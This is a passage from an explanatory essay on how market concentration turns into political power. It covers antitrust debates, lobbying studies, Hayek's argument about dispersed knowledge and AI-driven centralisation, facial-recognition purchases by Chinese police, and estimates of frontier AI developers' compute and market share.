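One of Pitofsky's examples was a wealthy family that buys the leading newspaper in each of the twenty largest American cities. The newspapers do not compete with one another, so an analysis of prices might show no problem. He thought the Sherman Act should be flexible enough to stop the purchase if Congress failed to act.

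He admitted that nobody can prove that massive concentration is incompatible with democracy, and that judges would struggle to weigh a vague political danger against a measurable loss of efficiency. He also opposed protecting small businesses from fair competition. He answered the objection that a trade association of small firms can lobby as well as one large firm by comparing such associations to cartels, which are hard to hold together when they have many members. He conceded that there were almost no data on the question.

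### Four routes from market power to political power

The economist Luigi Zingales named the fear the "Medici vicious circle" in 2017, after the banking family that came to control Florence. Money buys political power, which the owner uses to make more money. Wu's *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) and the work of Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, revived Brandeis's ideas, whose supporters are often called neo-Brandeisians. In The Sling, their opponents include "abundance" liberals, who argue that a firm's size is in itself less of a threat to democracy than the neo-Brandeisians claim.

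In the most familiar account, a company with little competition can charge more, spend some of the extra profit on lobbying and obtain rules that keep competitors out. Wu adds an argument from the economist Mancur Olson. Every firm in an industry benefits from a favourable law whether or not it helped to pay for the lobbying, so each is tempted to leave the lobbying to others. When there are fewer firms, each has more to gain and they can agree more easily to act together.

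A firm can also threaten to withdraw its service. In January 2021 Google warned that it might remove its search engine from Australia if parliament made it pay news publishers. The next month Facebook blocked news for Australian users, then restored it after the government agreed to amend the bill. Canada passed a similar law, and Facebook's owner, Meta, blocked news there from August 2023, but the government did not give way. Carrying out such a threat costs the company revenue, and the threat works only if customers have no good substitute. These threats also do not appear in records of lobbying payments.

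Personal wealth is a third route. Kurz estimates that monopoly profits peaked at 31 per cent of American corporate income before the First World War and have reached about 25 per cent since 1981. Shareholders can sell their claim to future monopoly profits as soon as the company's shares trade publicly, so founders become rich within a few years. He calculates that expected monopoly profits accounted for 75 per cent of the value of American shares in 2019. The owners can then spend money on politics under their own names or buy a means of communication. Kurz's examples are X and Meta, each controlled by one billionaire.

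Size can give a firm influence even when it faces plenty of competition. Khan and the law professor Zephyr Teachout's 2014 list of corporate powers includes a firm's influence over its employees and contractors, and its ability to count on a rescue because its collapse would do too much damage. McCarty and Shahshahani complain that many of the pair's examples do not separate size from concentration. The difference matters because breaking up a monopoly may leave several companies that are still large enough to need rescuing.

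### Testing the link with lobbying records

American law has required detailed lobbying reports since the late 1990s, and researchers have used them to test the first route. McCarty and Shahshahani assembled nearly a million records from 1999 to 2017. They measured the concentration of both markets and lobbying spending with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each firm's share. If economic concentration crowds others out of politics, the two measures should rise together.

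Across 211 yearly observations of industrial sectors, economic concentration was negatively related to lobbying concentration, though the relationship was often too weak to distinguish from chance. More concentrated sectors also spent no larger share of their revenue on lobbying, contrary to what Wu's argument from Olson implies. Among individual firms, a 1 per cent rise in revenue went with a 0.5 to 0.7 per cent rise in lobbying spending, so lobbying grew more slowly than revenue. The pattern was similar for the four largest firms in each sector.

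Lobbying varied a good deal from company to company. In an average year, only 39 of the 100 biggest lobbyists were also among the 100 biggest firms by revenue. Google reported no federal lobbying before 2003 but outspent the five other technology companies in the study from 2011. Apple often had the highest revenue of the six after 2010, but from 2012 only Twitter spent less on lobbying.

The sector results have serious gaps. Eight of the 20 sectors are missing, including manufacturing and retail, and the economic figures come from a census taken only every five years. The sectors are also very broad. "Information" combines newspapers and film studios with software companies, so a handful of firms could control one kind of software without the index showing it.

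In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) instead studied what happens when companies merge, using data from the same years on American firms that report to financial regulators. They treated two firms that eventually merged as one unit throughout, so that simply combining two lobbying budgets would not count as an increase. Their first method compared each unit's spending before and after the merger with that of firms that did not merge at the time, adjusting for revenue, industry trends and election cycles. Because companies choose when to merge, they also used a second method based on economy-wide merger waves and each firm's exposure to them.

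Lobbying spending rose after mergers under both methods. The average increase was $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or 15 to 35 per cent of what merging firms typically spent. A merger also made a company about two percentage points more likely to set up its first in-house lobbying team, and such teams tended to last. The effect on campaign contributions was smaller and not always statistically significant. Cowgill and colleagues checked whether firms were merely lobbying to get their mergers approved, but found little sign of extra spending in the six months before a merger.

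The two studies are not easy to reconcile. McCarty and Shahshahani's estimates imply that doubling a firm's revenue would raise its lobbying spending by 40 to 62 per cent. If two equal firms merged, the combined company would therefore spend 19 to 30 per cent less than the two did separately, but Cowgill and colleagues found that merged firms spent more. Something besides size seems to matter, plausibly the loss of a competitor, since the effect was stronger when both firms came from the same industry.

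The two studies can both be right because they address different questions. Trade associations also spent more after mergers, and if a whole industry lobbies harder, the largest firms' share of lobbying need not grow. The merger study gives better evidence on whether market power increases political effort, because it follows the same companies over time. McCarty and Shahshahani give reason to doubt that this effort drowns out smaller competitors.

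Neither study measured whether politicians did what the lobbyists wanted, and spending can be a poor guide to that. Agriculture spent the least of any sector, but McCarty and Shahshahani suggest that a few farm lobbies may get their way cheaply because hardly anyone opposes them. Corporate accounts also don't capture the third route. McCarty and Shahshahani cite a working paper on the 400 richest Americans, which found that their political donations rose roughly in proportion to their wealth. In a stricter comparison, donations rose by about 0.6 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in wealth.

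### Large firms as easier targets for politicians

The argument so far has assumed that firms capture politicians. In *Competition and Political Power*, the economists Francesco Ducci and Miller argue that writers on antitrust have missed an asymmetry that makes large firms easier for politicians to capture, and that regulators who try to fix this may make it worse.

Politicians have more reason to pressure a large media company than a small one, and more ways to do it. A president who wants better coverage gains little from bullying one of a thousand small newspapers, because the other 999 will carry on as before, but he can gain much more from bullying one of three television networks. A large company also depends on more official decisions, such as merger approvals, public contracts and import licences, so an official who cannot legally punish its journalism can use those decisions against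 it. In 2016 Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, said that Amazon had "a huge antitrust problem" and accused its founder, Jeff Bezos, of using the *Washington Post*, which he owned, to keep politicians from taxing the company. Bezos's fortune protected the newspaper from commercial failure, but Amazon gave politicians a way to threaten it.

Richard Nixon's dealings with the networks are a clearer case, because he recorded them. In a taped White House conversation in July 1971, he discussed an antitrust case against ABC, CBS and NBC with his aide Charles Colson. Nixon said that holding the threat over the networks might be more useful than carrying it out, and that he did not care about the economic gain. The Justice Department sued all three the following April. That October, after CBS broadcast a long report on the Watergate burglary, Colson telephoned the company's chairman to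 complain. CBS cut the second part to little more than half its planned length but still broadcast it, which a small station might not have dared to do.

Officials can also do a company a favour by not enforcing antitrust law against it. In April 1971 Nixon ordered the Justice Department to drop an appeal against the conglomerate ITT. Over the next few months ITT pledged up to $400,000 towards the Republican convention. Nobody proved that the pledge was a reward for the order. But because officials can choose whether to try to break up a large company, a company facing a break-up has a strong reason to please them.

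Some economists and lawyers oppose using antitrust law for political ends. Carl Shapiro argues that the rule of law would suffer if courts approved or blocked mergers according to the companies' political power. Herbert Hovenkamp expects organised interests to take over a politically driven antitrust policy. He points to the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, a law against price discrimination that a wholesale grocers' association promoted to protect its members from chain stores.

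Defenders of political antitrust can answer that the danger comes from discretion, which a fixed rule would limit. Harrington's cap of £2,000 a year on land left little for an official to negotiate. Timing matters too, because a government that prevents a merger has one fewer giant to threaten later, whereas a long-running case against an existing giant gives each new administration something to bargain with. Pitofsky's third concern also supports acting early. He thought it inconceivable that the government would leave a few companies alone if they dominated most major markets. He expected it to take direct control of them, which he saw as a reason to keep such companies from forming.

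Governments can capture small firms too. The Nazi government forced scattered producers into cartels, and a small publisher may give in to a tax inspector whom a large one could fight in court for years. Having many firms makes them harder to control, which helps most against a government that still has to respect some legal limits.

### What to expect from three to six firms

Kurz does not expect an industry with a handful of leaders to become more competitive by itself. In *Market Power Is Permanent, and Technological Competition Does Not Remove It* (2023), he argues that a race to develop a technology usually leaves one winner, or two or three firms that each dominate a segment. He cites Microsoft's $13 billion partnership with OpenAI as a case in which an established firm neutralised a potential rival. The example is less convincing now, because Microsoft listed OpenAI among its competitors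 in its 2024 annual report.

How hard such an industry will lobby depends on how much its members gain from a political favour. Cowgill and colleagues' model gives a way to estimate this. Firms sell the same product at a price of

*P* = *A* + *R* − *Q*,

where *A* stands for the size of the market, *Q* is total output and *R* is the benefit of a regulation that hampers outside competitors. Each unit costs 1 to make. If *n* firms choose their output independently, a standard result puts their combined profit at

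*n*(*A* + *R* − 1)² / (*n* + 1)².

Firms that compete with one another pass part of the benefit of *R* on to customers through lower prices. A monopolist keeps more of it. Cowgill and colleagues work through a merger of two firms into one, and the same formula gives the value of a given favour for other numbers of firms, setting its value to a monopolist at 100:

| Number of firms | Value to the whole industry | Value to each firm |
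|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 89 | 44 |
| 3 | 75 | 25 |
| 6 | 49 | 8 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.04 |

Three firms that lobby together have three quarters of a monopolist's motive to lobby, while each of six firms lobbying alone has about a twelfth. Wu and Pitofsky would expect so few firms to cooperate, at least on rules they all want, such as a licence that newcomers cannot afford. McCarty and Shahshahani's results suggest that smaller companies would keep lobbying against them.

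In a 2022 model by Steven Callander, Dana Foarta and Takuo Sugaya, market power and political power reinforce each other, but only up to a point. A leading firm that no rival threatens has little reason to pay for political protection. A politician who wants its support therefore gains by "managing" competition, keeping a rival strong enough to threaten the leader but not to overtake it. The model predicts less innovation as a result. An industry of three to six firms, with one or two ahead of the rest, would suit such a politician well.

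Those who fear government capture of firms instead expect officials to deal with each company separately and reward whichever complies first, since a firm that refuses risks losing the contract to one of a few well-known rivals. Evidence for this would be companies changing how they treat a government's critics soon after a threat or a favour. If firms are capturing the government, the rules should move towards what the companies had asked for. Both can happen at once, as in the bargain Crane describes, which gave each side what it wanted and harmed everyone else.

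Breaking up such an industry would have mixed effects. With the invented figures used earlier for independent owners, going from three firms to six raises a dissenter's chance of finding a backer from 14 to 26 per cent, but cuts the chance that every firm refuses an abusive government order from 12.5 to 1.6 per cent. A president could also call six chief executives almost as easily as three.

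## 1945 to 2025: dispersed knowledge as a limit on central power

Brandeis, Friedman and Pitofsky worried about what powerful people might do to others. Hayek's 1945 essay on knowledge argued for keeping economic decisions dispersed because even honest, well-meaning people at the centre cannot know enough to decide well. This argument depends on knowledge being hard to gather in one place, so a technology that makes gathering it easier could weaken the case for dispersal even if no one's property is taken.

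### What a planner cannot know

In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist government could not work out how best to use factories and materials, because they would have no real prices without private owners to trade them. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set the prices itself and adjust them when shortages appeared. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that such schemes assume one mind can have all the facts. If it could, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic, but nobody ever has all the facts.

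Hayek conceded that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he was interested in a humbler kind, the "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper earns his living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, an estate agent knows of opportunities that last a few days, and someone in a workshop knows that a machine is standing idle. A central office would need this knowledge in the form of statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be the ones that matter for the decision.

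Some practical knowledge is also hard to put into words, such as how a baker can tell by touch that dough is ready. The philosopher Michael Polanyi later called this tacit knowledge. Hayek's essay focuses more on how local and short-lived useful knowledge is. He thought economic problems arise only because things change, so planning would be much easier if nothing did.

People on the spot still need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that they learn it from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. Tens of thousands of people "whose identity could not be ascertained by months of investigation" adjust in the right direction without anyone giving an order.

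Hayek aimed this argument at monopolies as well as governments. He described monopoly, in which a whole industry plans for itself, as a halfway house between central planning and competition, and remarked that few people like it when they see it. A company that ran most of an economy would have the same trouble as a government ministry in learning what individual shopkeepers know.

### A second support for liberty

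Harrington's landowners and Friedman's patrons could restrain a ruler because they had resources of their own. In Hayek's argument from knowledge, the ruler has a selfish reason to leave people alone even if no one resists him, since he will be poorer if he makes their decisions for them. In this sense the argument supports liberty independently of property rights, because a state that owned everything would still do better to let shop managers choose their stock.

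The 1945 essay connects dispersed knowledge to liberty only briefly. Hayek wrote that nobody had yet designed an alternative to the price system that left individuals as free to choose their pursuits and use their own knowledge and skill. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he rested the case for individual freedom chiefly on everyone's unavoidable ignorance. He accepted that if some people knew everything, there would be little case for liberty.

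Dispersed knowledge protects only decisions about what to make and sell, so a ruler can leave bakers alone and still imprison newspaper editors. Even in the economy, it makes central planning damaging but doesn't prevent it. The Soviet government planned its economy centrally for some sixty years because its leaders were willing to let citizens endure the great hardship this caused.

Some planners hoped that computers would make central planning easier. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recounts how Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide Soviet computer network in 1962, which alarmed Washington enough for the CIA to set up a special task force. The Soviet leadership never funded the full system. In an essay published after his death in 1965, Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". He thought a computer could solve the planner's equations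 directly. Hayek's objection was that the planner would not have the right numbers to put into them.

### The internet's promise of dispersal

In the 1990s many people expected computers to disperse power instead. Anyone with a modem could publish to the world, so a dissenter would no longer need a printer, a broadcaster or a rich patron. In 1996 the activist John Perry Barlow told governments in a declaration that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace. In 2000 President Bill Clinton joked that China's attempt to control the internet was like trying to nail jelly to a wall. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama opened *The Great Disruption* (1999) with the widely held expectation that information technology would weaken large hierarchies in business and government.

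Two decades later, in a 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay written with Barak Richman and Ashish Goel, Fukuyama argued instead that a few platforms had come to dominate the spread of political information. Economies of scale, which the internet had seemed to abolish for publishers, had returned for platforms. A search engine costs billions to build but almost nothing to run for one more search, so the largest provider has the lowest cost per search. A social network is more useful to each member when more of their friends belong to it, and a company that handles more purchases learns more about what people buy. These advantages can keep growing across the whole world, whereas a steel mill eventually becomes too big to manage or too far from its customers. In August 2024 an American judge found that Google, which handled about 90 per cent of the country's searches, had illegally maintained a monopoly.

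Fukuyama and his co-authors compared the platforms' power to a loaded gun on a table. Citizens may trust the people now at the table not to pick it up, but they cannot know who will sit there next, so the worry applies even if no platform has misused its power.

The internet fulfilled some of this promise. Bloggers, podcasters and small traders reach audiences that once required a company, and protest movements in many countries have organised on social media. But although many people can now publish, a few owners control the means by which audiences find them. The number of people who use a technology is therefore a poor measure of how widely power over it is dispersed, since a handful of owners can control a technology that billions use.

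### A headquarters and two managers

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) used a mathematical model to study how AI changes Hayek's conclusion. They wrote the paper for a volume on transformative AI, by which they mean systems that can do all the cognitive work people can. One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. Each café, including its ovens and furniture, is an asset that either its manager or headquarters can own.

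The three parties first agree who will own the cafés. Each then invests effort, such as a manager's study of the neighbourhood's tastes. No contract can specify this effort, because nobody can foresee everything it might involve. Finally, the cafés earn money and the parties bargain over it.

Each party bears the full burden of its own effort but receives only part of what that effort produces, so everyone tends to do too little. Ownership determines what a party would have if the bargaining broke down. A manager who owns her café can threaten to run it alone, which raises her share of the proceeds and gives her more reason to work.

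The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard formula from game theory. It gives each of the three parties the average of what it adds when it joins the others, taken over every order in which they could join. The managers can combine only through headquarters, so a manager who joins before headquarters adds only what she can produce alone. This happens in half of the orders. In a sixth of them she joins when only headquarters is there, and in the remaining third she joins last. Her reward for extra effort is therefore half of what it would add if she worked alone, plus a sixth of what it would add with headquarters, plus a third of what it would add with everyone. The last part is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it doesn't affect the comparison between forms of ownership.

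Let the unit of value be what a little extra effort adds when the manager works with headquarters and her own café only. Two numbers then describe the situation:

- α, between 0 and 1, is what the same effort adds when she works alone in a café she owns.
- λ, at least 1, is what it adds when headquarters controls both cafés and coordinates them.

Under local ownership, the part of her reward that depends on ownership is 1/6 + α/2. The 1/6 comes from working with headquarters, and the α/2 from her ability to work alone.

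Adding Hayek's assumption makes each café useless without knowledge that only its manager has and cannot hand over. If headquarters owns both cafés but is dealing with only one manager, the second café adds nothing because its manager is missing. That bargain then includes no gain from coordination, and the manager's reward is only 1/6. Headquarters has the same incentive under either form of ownership, so local ownership produces the higher surplus, meaning the value of the output minus the cost of everyone's effort. This is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's Proposition 2, and it holds however large λ is.

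Suppose instead that the knowledge can be transferred along with the café. Headquarters can then run both cafés, and a manager who works with it has a reward of λ/6. She can still produce nothing alone, since the café isn't hers. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés. If the inequality holds, all three parties work harder, and the surplus rises because they were doing too little before (Proposition 1).

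If α = 0.2, the threshold is 1.6, so coordination has to make a manager's effort at least 60 per cent more valuable. If α = 0.5, the threshold is 2.5. A manager who can do well alone is costly to turn into an employee. The table gives the part of her reward that depends on ownership when λ = 2:

| | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager owns the café | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Headquarters owns it, knowledge stays with the manager | 0.17 | 0.17 |
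| Headquarters owns it, knowledge can move | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With α = 0.5 and λ = 2, managers work less hard under central ownership, but the surplus can still rise if headquarters' extra effort is valuable enough. Even a large gain from coordination does not favour central ownership while the managers' knowledge stays in their heads.

### How AI makes knowledge transferable

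Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several ways AI turns local knowledge into something a headquarters can own. Software that reads scanned documents makes archives and old business records searchable. Other systems study recordings of experts at work to learn skills that people cannot fully explain. AI also finds patterns that nobody knew, such as signs of fraud in millions of payments. The results end up in databases and model weights, which a company can copy at almost no cost.

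Their most direct reply to Hayek concerns a shopkeeper who knows that a particular customer loves peppermint ice cream. Walmart's analysts in Bentonville, Arkansas, can now learn the same thing from checkout data, so the shopkeeper's knowledge no longer gives her an advantage over head office.

The second change concerns how much a headquarters can think about at once. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to *N* cafés, of which headquarters can process only *K*. With similar managers, their sufficient condition (Proposition 3) becomes

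λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With ten cafés and α = 0.2, λ must exceed 6.2 if headquarters can handle two cafés, 2.5 if it can handle five, and 1.24 if it can handle all ten. Longer inputs, faster processing and the ability to look up facts in large collections all raise *K*, so AI can shift the advantage to the centre even if nothing changes in the cafés. The formula adds up incentives over all the managers, which can hide individual losses. If headquarters owns a café but cannot handle it, that café's manager has less reason to work than before.

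Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support the model with evidence from earlier computing. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a computer system to decide when each shop should mix dough, which varieties it should bake and when it should hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said that a manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it. In 1987 Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite, and central managers eventually decided what each shop stocked. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Across the private sector the equivalent share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have tended to grow, mostly in sales rather than staff.

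The cookie chain shows the mechanism, because computers there clearly took decisions away from shop managers. The national figures are weaker evidence, because many things besides computers helped large retailers. National concentration also rises when a national chain opens in a town with one grocer, even though the town's shop workers gain a second employer. None of these cases involves transformative AI. The abstract on the publisher's page is correspondingly cautious and says that powerful AI "can shift" control, while the September 2025 draft says that it "shifts" control.

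### Does the knowledge exist before people trade?

Many of Hayek's defenders think this approach misreads him. *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational* argues that people create economically relevant knowledge by trading when they have something at stake, so it does not exist beforehand for anyone to collect. A café owner may not know how much she would pay for a better location until one becomes available and she has to bid against a rival. If a planner abolished the bidding, even a superhuman AI would have nothing to learn from. Acemoglu (2023) similarly notes Hayek's view that markets discover or even produce new signals, and he reads the essay as a case for decentralisation in general. In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Heng-fu Zou accepts that AI strengthens some kinds of planning but maintains that Hayek's argument survives.

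This objection is stronger against a planned economy than against a giant company. Walmart can change a price in fifty shops and see what people buy, so it does not need to know in advance. Markets also create knowledge by experiment, but here one company runs the experiment and keeps the results. Walmart still relies on customers who can shop elsewhere and on suppliers whose prices reflect what other buyers will pay. Hayek similarly wrote that even a highly mechanised factory depends on a market for its roof tiles and stationery. AI could therefore make firms much larger without removing their need for markets. An economy of a few giants trading with one another would be closer to Hayek's halfway house than to the Soviet Union.

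The economist Avi Goldfarb, who wrote the published comment on the model, raises a different doubt in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*. He points out that much tacit knowledge is held at headquarters. A café chain's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while the local manager often follows a manual. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge transferable, a café owner could forecast demand and manage her stock without a franchise. In the model, AI would then raise α as well as λ. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.5, a coordination gain of 2 would no longer meet the condition for central ownership.

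Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards, but still expect ownership to be centralised where decisions depend heavily on one another. They and Goldfarb both cite a prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman of a billion-dollar company with one employee. To Brynjolfsson and Hitzig this suggests centralisation, because one person would control so much, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally be radical decentralisation, because one person could compete with a large corporation. Which of them is right depends on how many such companies there would be, and on how many people would still have a job or a business of their own.

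Goldfarb's case depends on wide access to AI, which he expects because earlier technologies spread quickly. By 2000, more than 90 per cent of large American workplaces used the internet for basic services. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and by late 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. These figures show that people will have the tools, but the internet's history shows that platforms may set the terms of use. The same problem affects Goldfarb's own example of independent business, the millions of small sellers on Shopify and Amazon's marketplace. Amazon's sellers decide what to sell, but the company can change their fees or close their accounts. Goldfarb accepts that competition between several models, and rules that permit open ones, would affect how much power the developers gain.

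Physical limits also keep some decisions local. A signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to steer itself, and some trading programs must run next to the exchange to reduce delay. A person on the spot may still decide better in rare cases with little data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy, though they add that local decisions may work better in turbulent periods. That last exception could be large, because Hayek thought change was what made local knowledge necessary. If AI makes products, prices and jobs change faster, it will increase the need for local knowledge as well as the centre's ability to gather and use it.

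### From efficiency to freedom

The model is about who should own a café to produce the largest surplus. It includes no government, votes or dissent. Whether it is relevant to freedom depends on what happens to the manager's ability to work alone, which α measures.

Suppose that α = 0.2 and λ = 2, that each unit of effort adds the same value, and that the cost of effort rises with its square. Central ownership then increases the surplus by about 5 per cent, leaving aside headquarters' own effort. It also reduces to zero what each manager could earn if she left. In the model, this fallback matters only because it makes her work harder, so the 5 per cent gain is enough to justify central ownership. Harrington and Friedman valued the fallback itself, because it makes people independent. A manager who owns her café can put a poster for the opposition in the window, and if the chain objects she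 can leave and take the café with her. A transfer of ownership can thus destroy an independent livelihood and still count as an improvement when only surplus is measured.

The parties in the model also choose the form of ownership together. If central ownership is more efficient, headquarters can afford to compensate the managers for giving up their cafés. A government does not have to ask for consent, and may want central control even when it is inefficient. Whether centralisation is efficient in the model therefore does not establish whether it will lead to political domination.

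Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss political effects separately from their economic model and describe three routes. Larger firms may lobby more effectively, and firms whose AI systems search and summarise the news may become gatekeepers of public debate. People who expect less reward for learning may also invest less in the education that supports civic life, though the paper calls this an open empirical question. The lobbying studies of American firms only partly support the first route, since mergers increased lobbying but concentrated industries did not spend a larger share of their revenue on it. The gatekeeper route is the least connected to the economic model, because a search company could shape what voters read even if every café in the country were owned by its manager.

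They also write that the political danger depends less on centralisation than on how power is made accountable. Competition law can block an efficient merger, and professional licensing can keep a human doctor in charge. Britain's post-war government let its power to direct labour lapse because voters valued free choice of work, and a democracy could refuse an efficient form of ownership for a similar reason. But it needs working democratic checks to do so, and centralisation might weaken them.

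Goldfarb is not convinced that the model supports conclusions about Hayek, command economies and socialism. He argues that if it did, the possibility of decentralisation would by the same logic promise a new era of "entrepreneurial democratic capitalism". He leaves others to judge whether the link is credible. Brynjolfsson has since become more emphatic. In an email reproduced in Hot Air's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026), he calls the risk of extreme economic and political concentration "very real" if society stays on its current path. This is his judgement, and the model does not prove it.

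### Facial recognition and unrest in China

A government needs much less knowledge to prevent protests than to plan an economy. It has to find out who attended a protest, but it can ignore what tin is worth to each manufacturer. In August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang, in north-east China, signed a contract for a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people. Hayek's tin users had been safe from that kind of surveillance because months of investigation would not have identified them.

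Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied whether unrest leads to such purchases and whether the purchases reduce unrest. They counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, using a database that extracts events from news reports. They searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition AI, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies. They compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter.

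More unrest in one quarter led to more public security purchases of facial-recognition AI in the next. About 18 extra incidents (one standard deviation) went with roughly 0.7 of an extra contract (0.20 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it rather than preparing for it.

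Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might still cause both unrest and spending. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which can bring people onto the streets or keep them at home but does not depend on police budgets. An algorithm chose the weather conditions that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. When they used only the unrest predicted this way, the effect on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. The exact size is uncertain because the method divides the data at random. Over 100 random starting points, the median estimate was 0.24, closer to the simple comparison.

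It was harder to measure whether the technology worked, because places with more unrest buy more of it. The researchers tested whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where the police already had more facial-recognition AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in the police's stock of this AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. The reduction was half or more where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, though cameras alone made no clear difference. Facial-recognition systems bought by public hospitals, schools and banks had no significant effect, which makes it less likely that the police purchases merely reflect a modern or well-run local government.

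This is good but not conclusive evidence that the technology helped to suppress unrest. The main estimate is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in only two of its four versions. Prefectures did not receive AI at random, and news reports may miss incidents that officials concealed. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, even though these differ in sensitivity.

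The police purchases also helped the companies. In the two years after winning a first public security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 per cent. Some of these products were for commercial customers, and firms became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues use "AI-tocracy" to mean a cycle in which the technology strengthens an autocratic government, whose purchases then improve the technology. They do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

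China had thousands of facial-recognition firms, and 1,095 of them received at least one public security contract. The police got what they wanted even though there were many suppliers, as the earlier calculation about refusal predicts when one willing company can replace another. The Chinese government can also punish a company that refuses, so the case does not show how firms would behave in a democracy with independent courts. Only a few companies can build general-purpose models, so a single refusal might have more effect there than in facial recognition.

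## 2020 to 2026: what the frontier AI firms hold

OpenAI published the weights of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for anyone to download. When it launched GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights and sold only access. Companies have offered most of the strongest models since then on the same terms. How concentrated the industry is depends on whether one looks at training models, owning chips or selling to businesses, because the companies that do each only partly overlap.

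### Chips and money

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts each developer's mix of chips into an equivalent number of H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip.

| Developer | Best estimate (H100s) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
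| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because both companies also use their chips for other work, such as choosing which posts and adverts people see, and outsiders can only guess at the split. The list leaves out Chinese developers, although Epoch AI (2026) accepts that developers with less compute can belong to the frontier if their models compete globally. The six leading Chinese developers earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

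The five American developers probably do not use most of the world's AI compute. The best estimates of their compute add up to 6.1 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the worldwide total in operation at about 16 million, which would give them 38 per cent. If new chips take longer to install than Epoch assumes, the total could be 12 million and their share just over half. Other companies use the rest for smaller language models, image generators, biology and robotics. The two largest independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are growing faster than the industry. If two firms with 20 per cent of the world's compute quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. Epoch calls this a naive illustration, since chip factories might not keep up.

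Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from such companies. The companies that train the leading American models and those that own most of the world's AI chips number eight in total.

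The cost of building frontier AI keeps most newcomers out. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

Training a single model can take much less computation. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly 1/86 as many, and scored slightly higher on Epoch's combined index of capabilities. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap. Followers can reuse methods that others discovered at great expense. Such comparisons count only final training runs,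 while most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments.

### Whose models businesses use

The 88 per cent figure for three firms' share of business use comes from Menlo Ventures' *2025* (2025), an annual report by a Californian venture capital firm. Menlo surveyed 495 American decision-makers about how much of their AI work used each model. It weighted the answers by the scale of each application and compared them with reported revenues where it could. Anthropic had 40 per cent, OpenAI 27 and Google 21. Menlo discloses in the report that it is an investor in Anthropic.

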